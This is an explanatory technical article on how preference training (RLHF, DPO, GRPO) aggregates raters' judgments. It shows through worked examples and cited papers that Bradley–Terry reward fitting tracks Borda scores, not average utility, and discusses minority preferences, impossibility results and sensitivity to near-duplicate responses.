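# Where averaging happens in alignment objectives and why the order of aggregation matters

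## How preference training works and where it takes averages

In preference training, developers adjust a language model using people's judgments of its responses. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method used to train the first version of ChatGPT. Raters compare responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write responses that the second model scores highly.

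Preference training has to turn many people's judgments into one number per response, so it takes many averages. Most of them come right before or after a step that applies a curved function, a vote or a cut-off, and the result depends on whether the average or that step comes first. This choice is the order of aggregation, where aggregation means turning many values into one by any rule.

### One comparison, from rater to trained model

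Suppose a user asks whether to lend money to a brother. The model writes response A, which advises against it, and response B, which suggests a written agreement. A rater reads both and picks B. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for its InstructGPT models. The contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs like A and B, and a ranking of nine contains 36.

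The developers then fit a reward model, a function $r(x,y)$ that gives one score to a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. To learn scores from choices they need a link function, a curve that turns a difference in scores into a probability of choosing one response over the other. The usual curve is the sigmoid, $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, and with it the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ is $\sigma(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))$. This is the Bradley–Terry model. A gap of 0 means a coin toss, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 4 means 98%. Fitting consists of minimising the logistic loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the choices people made:

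$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{(y,y')}\,\mathbb{E}_{i}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-})\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, $i$ is a rater, $y^{+}$ is the response rater $i$ preferred, and $y^{-}$ is the other response in the pair. The reward $r$ has no index $i$ because all raters share it.

In the last stage the language model becomes a policy $\pi$, a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, and training pushes it towards high reward:

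$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The second term is the KL penalty. It measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before this stage, by averaging $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. Without it, the policy can wander off to strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. A smaller KL weight $\gamma$ means stronger optimisation. (Most papers write $\beta$ for this weight. Using $\gamma$ leaves $\beta$ free for comparison sharpness, the reliability with which a person picks the response they value more.)

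This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write out as

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\gamma\big)$$

Their method, DPO, solves this equation for the reward and substitutes the result into the logistic loss, so the policy itself serves as the reward model. Reinforcement learning with automatic checkers keeps the policy stage but replaces the learned reward with a program that returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Lambert (2025) reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many of the reasoning models trained this way also drop the KL penalty.

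The loss depends only on differences in reward, so adding the same constant to every response's reward for a given prompt does not change the predicted choices. Rafailov and colleagues prove that it does not change the best policy either. Developers therefore choose the constant by convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shift the scores so that responses written by their contractors average zero. Changing the scale of the rewards can change the best policy, because halving every reward has the same effect on it as doubling $\gamma$.

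### Six things to average over

The two formulas show four averages openly: over prompts, pairs of responses, raters and sampled responses. Two more sit inside the symbols.

One average runs over tokens, the word fragments that a model writes one at a time. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the KL penalty builds up token by token, while the reward usually arrives once, at the end of the response, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The training algorithm must merge the token-level terms into a single loss, in which long and short responses can carry different weights.

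The other average is over objectives, because a reward often combines several criteria. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a judge model gives a yes-or-no verdict on each item of a rubric, and the reward combines the verdicts, with positive weights for wanted behaviour and negative weights for unwanted behaviour. According to *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026), developers also usually use weighted sums when they mix automatic checks with human preferences. The paper's alternative ranks responses by correctness first and uses preference only to order equally correct responses, so even a large amount of style can no longer make up for a wrong answer.

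| Average over | Where it happens | Nonlinear step beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Reward-model loss | Sigmoid and logarithm, or a majority vote on the labels |
| Pairs of responses | Reward-model loss | Sigmoid and logarithm |
| Objectives | Inside the reward | Yes-or-no verdicts, cut-offs, strict priorities |
| Tokens | KL penalty and policy update | Division by response length |
| Sampled responses | Policy update | Division by a standard deviation |
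| Prompts | Both stages, and testing | Pass marks |

Two plain averages can also give different results when the groups differ in size. If one prompt has 36 pairs and another has six, pooling all 42 gives the first prompt six times the weight of the second. Averaging within each prompt first gives them equal weight. Ouyang and colleagues kept all the pairs from a prompt together and averaged over them. They did this mainly because the reward model overfitted after a single pass when they shuffled the pairs into one dataset.

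### When the order changes the answer

The general fact behind all this is Jensen's inequality. Take the numbers 1 and 3. Their mean is 2, and the square of 2 is 4. Square them first and the mean of 1 and 9 is 5. For any convex function $f$, one that curves upwards as squaring does, the function of the average never exceeds the average of the function:

$$f\big(\mathbb{E}[X]\big) \le \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\big]$$

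The inequality reverses for a concave function, such as the logarithm. For a linear function, the two sides are equal, so the order of averaging doesn't matter. Expected reward is linear. If each rater had a known utility for each response, averaging over raters and then over the policy's responses would give the same number as averaging in the opposite order. The order also doesn't matter for a weighted sum of reward models with fixed weights.

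The sigmoid is convex below zero and concave above it, so averaging before applying it can give a higher or lower probability than averaging afterward. For example, one rater values response A over response B by 4 units, and two others value B over A by 1 unit each. If we average the differences first, A leads by two thirds of a unit, which the sigmoid turns into a 66% chance of choosing A. If we apply the sigmoid to each rater first, the three probabilities (98%, 27% and 27%) average to 51%. If the same raters each vote for the response they value more, B wins two to one.

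Lambert notes the same effect across tokens in reward models that score each token and pool the scores into a probability that the whole response is correct. For token scores of 0 and 4, averaging before applying the sigmoid gives 0.88, while averaging afterward gives 0.74.

The loss takes logarithms before averaging, so training maximises the average log-probability of the observed choices, which is a different goal from maximising their average probability. For example, one reward model might give the choices in two comparisons probabilities of 0.99 and 0.11, while another gives 0.5 to both. The first has the higher average probability (0.55 against 0.5), but the second has a much higher average log-probability, because the logarithm falls steeply near zero and so heavily penalises a confident mistake. A rare judgment that contradicts a confident model therefore has a large effect on the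 fit.

The order of aggregation also matters when an objective takes a maximum. If one rater values response A at 1 and response B at 0, and another rater values them the other way around, the best single response has an average score of 0.5. Picking the best response for each rater and then averaging gives 1. Averaging before applying a threshold can also hide a failure. If the pass rate (the probability that a response counts as acceptable) is 100% on one prompt and 80% on another, the average meets a 90% requirement, but the second prompt fails if the requirement applies to each prompt.

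GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The division erases differences of scale between prompts. For example, rewards of 0 and 1 on one prompt and rewards of 0 and 10 on another both become −1 and +1.

### Average utility as a standard

To say what an order of aggregation gets wrong, one needs a standard to hold it against. The most common in this literature is average utility, also known as utilitarian welfare. If $u_i(y)$ is a number for how good response $y$ is for person $i$, the standard ranks responses by

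$$W(y) = \mathbb{E}_{i}\big[u_i(y)\big]$$

The equally weighted average of people's utilities is a convenient benchmark here because it is linear. If a method has full information about everyone's utilities and still departs from this average, the cause must be either unequal weights or a nonlinear step.

Averaging also has a respectable argument behind it. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem that a social preference must be a weighted sum of individual utilities if it obeys the axioms of expected-utility theory and is indifferent whenever every individual is indifferent. However, the theorem does not determine the weights, and equal weights mean little unless people's utilities are measured in the same unit.

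Other standards are just as coherent as average utility. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares a response worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The two have the same average utility. The first has higher Nash welfare, which multiplies utilities instead of adding them (2 × 2 against 3 × 1 for one person from each half). It is also better under the egalitarian rule, which depends only on the worst-off person's utility. Someone who worries about minorities may well want one of these standards.

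Averaging utilities assumes that one unit of utility means the same amount for everyone. Expected-utility theory doesn't justify this assumption, because it fixes each person's scale only up to a choice of zero and unit. The choice of zero doesn't affect which response has the highest average, because adding 5 to all of one person's utilities raises every response's average equally. But the choice of unit can. Suppose there are two people, and the first gains 1 from A over B while the second gains 2 from B over A, so B has the higher average. If we measure the first person's utility in units a third as large, their gain becomes 3 and A has the higher average, even though neither person's preferences have changed.

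Choice data cannot determine the unit of each person's utility. In a Bradley–Terry model with a personal sharpness $\beta_i$, the chance that person $i$ picks A is $\sigma(\beta_i(u_i(A)-u_i(B)))$, and only the product inside the sigmoid can be estimated from the data. A rater who picks A nearly every time may care about it intensely, or may care slightly and be very consistent. Researchers therefore assume a scale. When Halpern and colleagues measure how much average utility a method can lose, they restrict everyone's utilities to lie between 0 and 1. This convention is reasonable, but it caps how much any one person can count, which is an ethical choice.

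### Pooling people who disagree is a decision

When raters share a view and differ only because they make mistakes, fitting the logistic loss is ordinary statistical estimation. More data then brings the estimate closer to the view they share.

Suppose that in one population every rater is unsure and picks A over B 60% of the time, while in another 60% of raters always pick A and 40% always pick B. Both populations produce the same pooled data, the same loss and the same fitted reward gap, $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. That gap matches every rater's preferences in the first population but no rater's in the second, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind only measures the 60% more precisely. The policy is then optimized using this gap. If A and B start out equally likely and $\gamma$ is 0.1, the exponential in the optimal policy turns odds of 1.5 to 1 into $1.5^{10}$, about 58 to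 1, so the response that 40% of raters in the second population prefer appears less than 2% of the time.

Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so more than a quarter of judgments conflicted, through error or difference in values. They also trained reward models on four fifths of the contractors and tested them on the rest. Accuracy was 72.4% for the contractors used in training and 69.6% for the others, so within that pool one group's preferences predicted another's well. This is weak evidence about the public at large, because the contractors had all passed the same screening test and worked mostly on English prompts. Ouyang and colleagues themselves describe the result of their training as alignment to "a specific group of people".

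Once people do disagree, some rule has to choose between them, and social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, shows how much hangs on which rule. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters who rank three options:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
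| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so C wins with 25 points against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs uses the head-to-head majorities, which form a cycle because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method discards the narrowest majority, A's win over B, so B comes first.

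No other rule is perfect either. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, a rule that turns any set of individual rankings into a consistent social ranking must override a unanimous preference, let the order of two options depend on how people rank a third, or let one person dictate the result.

Reward-model training is one of these rules, even if nobody chose it as one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that the score learned from pooled comparisons depends on how developers sampled the pairs, which model of choice they assumed and which loss they minimised, and that it does not recover a neutral human preference. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, treat the loss function as the voting rule and design losses that imitate other rules. The standard logistic loss is close to the Borda count, which rewards a response for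 its average win rate against the responses it is compared with.

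## Averaging people's choices instead of their utilities

A win rate counts choices, regardless of how much each person stands to gain. Suppose each of many people compares responses A and B once. Person $i$ values A over B by $\Delta_i = u_i(A) - u_i(B)$ and picks A with probability $\sigma(\beta\Delta_i)$, where the comparison sharpness $\beta$ is the same for everyone. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) point out that such data reveal the average of the sigmoids, $\mathbb{E}_i[\sigma(\beta\Delta_i)]$. But the sign of $\mathbb{E}_i[\Delta_i]$ determines which response has the higher average utility, so A's win rate can be below one half even when its average utility is higher.

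With only two responses to score, the reward gap $g$ that fits best is the one for which $\sigma(g)$ equals A's win rate:

$$g = \sigma^{-1}\Big(\mathbb{E}_i\big[\sigma(\beta\Delta_i)\big]\Big)$$

If the averaging came before the sigmoid, the gap would be $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_i[\Delta_i]$.

### A small group with a lot at stake

If 80% of a population prefers B by 1 unit and 20% prefers A by 6 units, the average difference is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 6 = +0.40, so A is better on average. With $\beta = 1$, someone in the majority picks A 26.9% of the time and someone in the minority picks it 99.8% of the time, which gives A a win rate of 0.415. The fitted gap is $\log(0.415/0.585) = -0.34$, so the reward model scores B higher.

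The policy stage then magnifies the error. If A and B start out equally likely and the KL weight $\gamma$ is 0.1, the trained policy gives B about 31 times as often as A, whereas a policy trained on the true average would give A about 55 times as often as B.

Changing how much the minority cares makes almost no difference to the fit:

| Minority's preference for A | Average difference | A's win rate | Fitted gap |
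|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −0.40 | 0.391 | −0.44 |
| +4 | 0 | 0.412 | −0.36 |
| +6 | +0.40 | 0.415 | −0.34 |
| +60 | +11.20 | 0.415 | −0.34 |

Once the minority picks A nearly every time, stronger preferences barely raise A's win rate. However strong its preference, the minority would need to make up at least about 32% of the population for A to win half of the comparisons. Under average utility, a minority with a preference of +6 needs to make up only a little over 14% for A to come out ahead. The slope of the sigmoid is 0.197 at −1 and 0.0025 at +6, so a slight change in a majority member's preference moves the win rate about 80 times as much as the same change in a minority member's.

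Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give an example. A company builds an assistant that helps high-school students apply to college, and trains it on which answers customers say they find helpful. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. Average utility would be higher if the assistant mentioned the grant, because leaving it out makes the majority's answers only marginally better, while low-income students lose advice they rely on to work out how to afford college.

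This hypothetical example has two separate problems. The company's customers are disproportionately rich, which a better sample would correct. But even a representative sample could give the same result if low-income students were a small enough minority. A student's income is an example of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, which is information that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. If the prompts mentioned family income, a single reward model could score the grant information highly for some students and low for others instead of merging the two groups.

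### Why the fitted reward follows the Borda score

With more than two responses, the reward model has to fit many win rates at once. Halpern and colleagues show how it does this in an idealised case with unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely chosen reward for every response.

Fix a prompt, and let $D$ be the distribution from which developers draw responses for comparison. Write $P(y \succ z)$ for the win rate of $y$ against $z$, already averaged over people. The Borda score of $y$ is its average win rate against a random opponent:

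$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\big]$$

The logistic loss for this prompt is

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y,z\sim D}\Big[P(y \succ z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\Big]$$

Raising $r(y)$ a little has two effects. In comparisons that $y$ wins, the log-probability of the observed choice goes up at the rate $1-\sigma(r(y)-r(z))$. In comparisons that $y$ loses, it goes down at the rate $\sigma(r(y)-r(z))$. Wins have weight $P(y\succ z)$ and losses have weight $1-P(y\succ z)$. When we add the two effects, the terms that contain both $P$ and $\sigma$ cancel, which leaves

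$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r(y)} = D(y)\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\Big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) - P(y\succ z)\Big]$$

At the minimum $r^*$ this derivative is zero for every response, so

$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\Big[\sigma\big(r^*(y)-r^*(z)\big)\Big]$$

The left side is the actual average win rate of $y$, and the right side is the average win rate that the model predicts for it. The right side depends on $y$ only through $r^*(y)$, and it increases with $r^*(y)$ because every sigmoid in the average does. The fitted reward therefore ranks responses in the same order as their Borda scores.

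Siththaranjan and colleagues show that adding the usual penalty on squared rewards doesn't change the ranking. In the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, the ratio $\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ rises with the reward, so training increases the probability of the responses with the highest Borda scores by the largest factor. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove the same for DPO in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*.

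Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952 and Lester Ford in 1957, and Henry Daniels and Thomas Jech later restated it. All of them assumed that one Bradley–Terry model had generated the results, which makes the equation unsurprising because predicted and actual win rates then agree for every pair. *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) states the result in the form closest to the one above. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to RLHF, where it matters because it still holds when people disagree and no single reward can reproduce their choices.

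Shirali and colleagues prove that a mixture of different people's Bradley–Terry models is not, in general, a Bradley–Terry model. The fit then matches each response's average win rate but gets individual pairs wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct an example with three responses and raters who always pick the one they value more:

| Response | Utility | Average utility | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
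| A | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for the rest | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2.0 | 0.33 |

(The Borda scores count a comparison of a response with itself as half a win. The people who value B at 1 all value A at 0.)

A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and B beats C by 90 to 10. A wins every majority vote and has by far the highest average utility, but B gets the highest reward because its large win over C outweighs its loss to A. In a Bradley–Terry model, odds of 1.5 to 1 for A over B and 9 to 1 for B over C would imply odds of 13.5 to 1 for A over C, a win rate of 93% instead of the actual 60%. The closest fit to all three win rates gives A a reward of 1.03, B 1.17 and C 0. With these rewards, the model predicts that B beats A 54% of the time, although 60% of people prefer A.

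Here the majority prefers the option with the higher average utility, but the fitted reward ranks the options differently. So the problem with pooled training is not simply that it follows the majority instead of the average.

### Percentiles in place of utilities

Siththaranjan and colleagues also write the Borda score in a way that shows where strong preferences lose their weight. Suppose person $i$ always picks the response they value more. Let $F_i(u)$ be the share of the compared responses that this person values at less than $u$, with ties counted as half. This is the distribution function of the person's utilities. Against a random opponent, response $y$ wins person $i$'s vote with probability $F_i(u_i(y))$, so averaging over people gives

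$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_i\Big[F_i\big(u_i(y)\big)\Big] \qquad\text{compared with}\qquad W(y) = \mathbb{E}_i\big[u_i(y)\big]$$

The Borda score thus converts each person's utility into a percentile before averaging, while average utility averages the utilities directly. If people choose with Bradley–Terry noise, the same argument holds with $F_i$ replaced by the smoother curve $\mathbb{E}_{z}[\sigma(\beta(u-u_i(z)))]$.

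Percentiles shrink the differences between utilities at the ends of the scale. If a person's utilities roughly follow a normal distribution, moving a response from the middle to one standard deviation above it raises its percentile by 34 points. Moving it from two standard deviations above to three raises it by only about 2. Someone who values five responses at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 has the same influence as someone who values them at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 400.

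Percentiles also have no unit. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten doesn't change the order in which they rank the responses, so with perfectly reliable raters nobody has to decide how one person's unit compares with another's. But the Borda score still involves a comparison between people, because it puts everyone on the same scale from 0 to 1, including people who hardly care about any of the responses.

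A simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows the effect on training. Each response is a number $a$ between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everyone's utility is $a$. From 0.8 upwards, half of the people get $2a$ and the other half get 0, so the average utility is still $a$ and the response with the highest average is 1. The Borda score rises to 0.9 just below $a = 0.8$, drops to 0.45 at 0.8, and reaches only 0.55 at $a = 1$. The reward learned from simulated comparisons closely followed the Borda score. A policy that maximised this reward would choose a response just below 0.8, which gives up a fifth of the achievable average utility but avoids responses that half of the people find worthless.

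### When the order does little harm

Near zero the sigmoid is almost a straight line, $\sigma(t) \approx \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 t$. At $t = 0.5$ the line gives 0.625 and the sigmoid gives 0.622. If $\beta\Delta_i$ stays in this range for everyone, the win rate is nearly one half plus a quarter of the average difference, so it ranks the responses almost exactly as average utility does. For example, dividing all the differences in the 80/20 population by ten gives −0.1 for the majority and +0.6 for the minority. A now wins 50.9% of comparisons, and the fitted gap is 0.037, close to the true average of 0.04.

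Dividing the differences by ten has the same effect on people's choices as lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.1, so noisier raters give a better ranking here. In the original 80/20 population, A wins if $\beta$ is below about 0.44 and B wins if it is higher. This happens because people make fewer mistakes when they care more, so how often they make mistakes indicates how much they care. A perfectly reliable rater makes the same choice whether the difference is 1 or 60, so their choices don't show the size of the difference.

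Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, likewise attribute the unavoidable loss of average utility to the sigmoid's nonlinearity, and their lower bound on the worst-case loss goes to zero as $\beta$ approaches zero. But noise increases the amount of data needed. A's lead of 0.9 percentage points would exceed two standard errors only after about 12,000 comparisons.

Shirali and colleagues use a Taylor expansion to estimate how much the order matters. With $\beta$ set to 1 and $\bar\Delta$ for the average difference,

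$$\mathbb{E}_i\big[\sigma(\Delta_i)\big] \;\approx\; \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}_i(\Delta_i)$$

The last term is the correction for averaging after the sigmoid, and it grows with the variance, which measures how much people disagree. The second derivative $\sigma''$ is at most 0.097 in magnitude, so if the standard deviation of people's differences is 1 unit, the order of aggregation can change the win rate by at most 4.8 percentage points. In the 80/20 population, the variance is 7.84 and the formula gives a win rate of 41.3%, close to the true 41.5%. The formula becomes inaccurate when preferences are more extreme. If the minority's preference is +60, it gives 99.6%, while the true win rate is still 41.5%.

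Large disagreements can also be harmless. Person $i$'s utility is $u_i(y) = W(y) + \varepsilon_i(y)$, where $W(y)$ is the average utility and $\varepsilon_i(y)$ is that person's departure from it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fit ranks responses by average utility if the departures are independent and follow the same distribution for every response (along with a mild condition that close calls occur). When A and B are each compared with a third response, the differences in utility then have the same distribution except for their averages, so whichever of A and B has the higher average utility wins at least as often. These conditions roughly hold when raters share a standard and misjudge individual responses at random.

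The Pell Grant example violates the condition. Information about the grant is very valuable to a few students and has slightly negative value for the rest, while the value of other advice presumably varies much less. With two responses, this kind of skew causes the reversal in order. If people's differences in utility between the two responses are distributed symmetrically around the average, the win rate is above one half exactly when the average difference is above zero.

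Even then, the fitted gap is too small. Suppose half the people prefer A by 4 units and the other half prefer B by 2. A leads by 1 unit on average and wins 55% of comparisons, but the fitted gap is only 0.20, so training on this prompt pushes towards A only a fifth as hard as it would if everyone preferred A by 1 unit. A cautious developer may be happy with that, since it weakens optimisation where people disagree most.

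Shirali and colleagues measured how often the order matters with simulated raters. They relabelled a public dataset of chatbot conversations as if three types of user had judged it, one preferring long text, one short text and one medium lengths. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, as a reward model on these labels. The reward model agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test cases. When they instead drew labels for each pair until all three types agreed, which in theory recovers the average reward, agreement rose to 93.9%. This suggests that the order of aggregation caused about four points of the ten-point shortfall and ordinary learning error caused the rest. Real disagreements are seldom as simple as three preferences about length, so the figure doesn't transfer directly to human raters.

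### Why more comparisons do not help

It would be convenient if developers could detect the problem in the data and correct for it. With one anonymous comparison per person, they can't. Consider two populations:

- In the first, 80% of people prefer B by 1 unit and 20% prefer A by 6. The average difference is +0.40.
- In the second, everyone prefers B by about 0.345 units, so the average difference is −0.345.

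With $\beta$ equal to 1, A's win rate is 41.5% in both populations (the exact figure for the second population is the log-odds of the first population's win rate). Datasets of any size therefore have the same distribution whichever population they come from, so a method that ranks A first is wrong about the second population, and one that ranks B first is wrong about the first. Choosing at random can't be right more than half the time in both populations.

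Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the same result for raters who make no mistakes. If half the people prefer B by 3 units and half prefer A by 1, the vote is tied and B is better by 1 unit on average. If the sizes of the two preferences are swapped, the vote is still tied, but A is better by 1 unit on average. Shirali and colleagues extend the impossibility result to every continuous model of choice, as long as there are at least two responses and two types of user.

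Halpern and colleagues note one exception, a linear link function. Gölz and colleagues describe an earlier voting model of this sort, in which each person votes for an option with a probability equal to its utility for them, so the number of votes an option receives is an unbiased estimate of its total utility. But probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, so no link function can remain linear if preferences can be arbitrarily strong.

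Getting around the impossibility requires either assumptions about how people differ or another kind of data. Aiyer and Shao prove that repeated comparisons by the same person can supply the missing information, but such repeats are scarce in practice. LM Arena, a website that ranks language models by letting visitors vote between two answers, had a dataset of 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in January 2024, an average of fewer than three per user.

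Asking for numerical scores would bypass the sigmoid. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that least-squares regression on people's utilities converges to the average utility of each response, because the mean minimizes the average squared error. But this only works if raters can state their utilities on a common scale and are willing to do so honestly.

### The case for limiting strong preferences

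If 1% of raters report that they value A over B by 100 units and the other 99% prefer B by 1, the average difference is +0.01, so average utility favours A. The 1% may face a serious harm that the others don't, but they may also be fanatics or people exaggerating to influence the result. When comparisons are pooled, they can add at most one percentage point to A's win rate, which brings it to 27.6% under the Bradley-Terry model. Siththaranjan and colleagues, whose own remedy is to learn a distribution of scores for each response, concede that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

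The cap limits what people can gain from exaggerating, but it doesn't make honesty the best strategy. Someone who prefers B by 1 unit and answers naturally picks A 27% of the time. Always picking B instead would about double their downward pull on A's win rate. The Borda count is also known to be vulnerable to tactical ranking, in which voters place a favourite's strongest rival below options they like less. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters could influence a reward model by misreporting their preferences.

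Some economists instead praise the Borda count for taking account of how strongly people feel. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin argues that Kenneth Arrow went too far in requiring the social ranking of two options to depend only on how each person ranks those two. That requirement rules out any use of intensity. Maskin replaces it with a weaker condition and proves that only the Borda count satisfies this condition together with several widely accepted axioms. The weaker condition lets the result between two candidates also depend on how many others each voter ranks between them, as Gendler (2024) explains in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*.

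Maskin's argument is compatible with the criticism of Borda in the Pell Grant example. Borda does register intensity, because a person who ranks eight responses between A and B has more influence on that pair than a person who ranks A and B next to each other. But it measures intensity by counting the responses in between, so its accuracy depends on which responses the developers happened to sample. With only two responses, a reliable rater with a lot at stake has the same influence as one who is nearly indifferent.

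The other main argument for Borda is that it favours responses most people find acceptable. Halpern and colleagues explain that it tends to choose compromises that no subgroup strongly objects to, and marks down divisive responses. They also report the classic complaint that this gives bland responses an advantage over distinctive ones.

Shirali and colleagues illustrate the complaint with three equally common types of reader:

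| Summary | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average utility but the highest Borda score. If $\beta$ is 1, it beats each of the others only 50.3% of the time. With $\gamma$ at 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the trained policy would write medium summaries 36% of the time, compared with about 2% for a policy trained on average utility. So the main effect when $\beta$ is 1 is that the policy chooses almost evenly among the summaries. If raters never made mistakes, the medium summary would beat each of the others by two to one, and the policy would strongly favour it.

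The same researchers found a similar pattern in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated utilities separately for Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned towards neither party. The Borda score ranked the third of the four answers highest, although it was no group's favourite. Average utility favoured "not at all likely". The researchers selected this question from a large collection, and the answers describe people's own plans, not text written by a model. The result shows that real opinions can produce this pattern, but not how common it is.

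Whether the medium summary is a bad choice depends on the standard. It gives every reader a utility of 1, while each of the other two summaries leaves two of the three types of reader with nothing. Someone who cares most about the worst-off reader would choose it, and so would someone who maximises Nash welfare, the product of people's utilities. But this doesn't justify pooled comparisons in general. In the Pell Grant example, pooled comparisons teach the assistant to stop mentioning the grant, and the worst-off are the low-income students who then don't hear about it.

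## Averaging over the responses compared, with one shared reward function

A response's Borda score averages over people and over the other responses it is compared with. Those are whichever responses the developers sampled for the same prompt, so the sampling implicitly sets the weights in the average.

### A paraphrase that changes the winner

Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. C is a slightly worse paraphrase of B. If raters only compare A and B, A wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Adding C gives these win rates:

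| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 |

B now ranks first because it beats its own paraphrase by a wide margin, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The fitted gap goes from 0.41 in A's favour to 0.31 in B's favour. With equal starting odds and $\gamma$ at 0.1, a policy that gave A about 58 times as often as B would now give B about 21 times as often as A.

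The result depends on how often C turns up. If C makes up a share $d_C$ of the sampled responses, and a comparison of a response with itself counts as half a win, B's lead over A is

$$0.4\,d_C - 0.1\,(1-d_C)$$

This is positive once C makes up more than a fifth of the sample, assuming everyone notices that C is worse than B. With equal sampling, B overtakes A only if more than 80% of people pick B over C. If people can't tell B and C apart and split evenly, B's score is 0.45 and A stays ahead.

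Duplicating one response can also change the order of two others. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) gives an example in which 40% of people rank three responses X, Y, Z, 30% rank them Z, X, Y, and 30% rank them Y, Z, X, with some noise in their choices. X has the highest average utility and the highest Borda score, 0.53 against 0.50 for Y. Adding an exact copy of Z changes the scores to 0.51 for X and 0.53 for Y, because the copy doubles the weight of comparisons with Z, and Y wins 64% of those while X wins 45%.

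### Near-duplicates in generated text

Developers usually sample the responses from a language model, which produces many near-duplicates. Halpern and colleagues explain that the model puts most of its probability on a few kinds of answer, each of which can appear in many wordings, orders and lengths. The number of variants of an answer that reach the raters then depends largely on how the responses happen to be sampled and filtered.

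Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured this repetition using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that similar texts get similar numbers. Even with sampling settings that favour variety, one model's responses to the same open-ended prompt typically had an average similarity above 0.8, where identical texts score 1. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, the answers fell into two main clusters.

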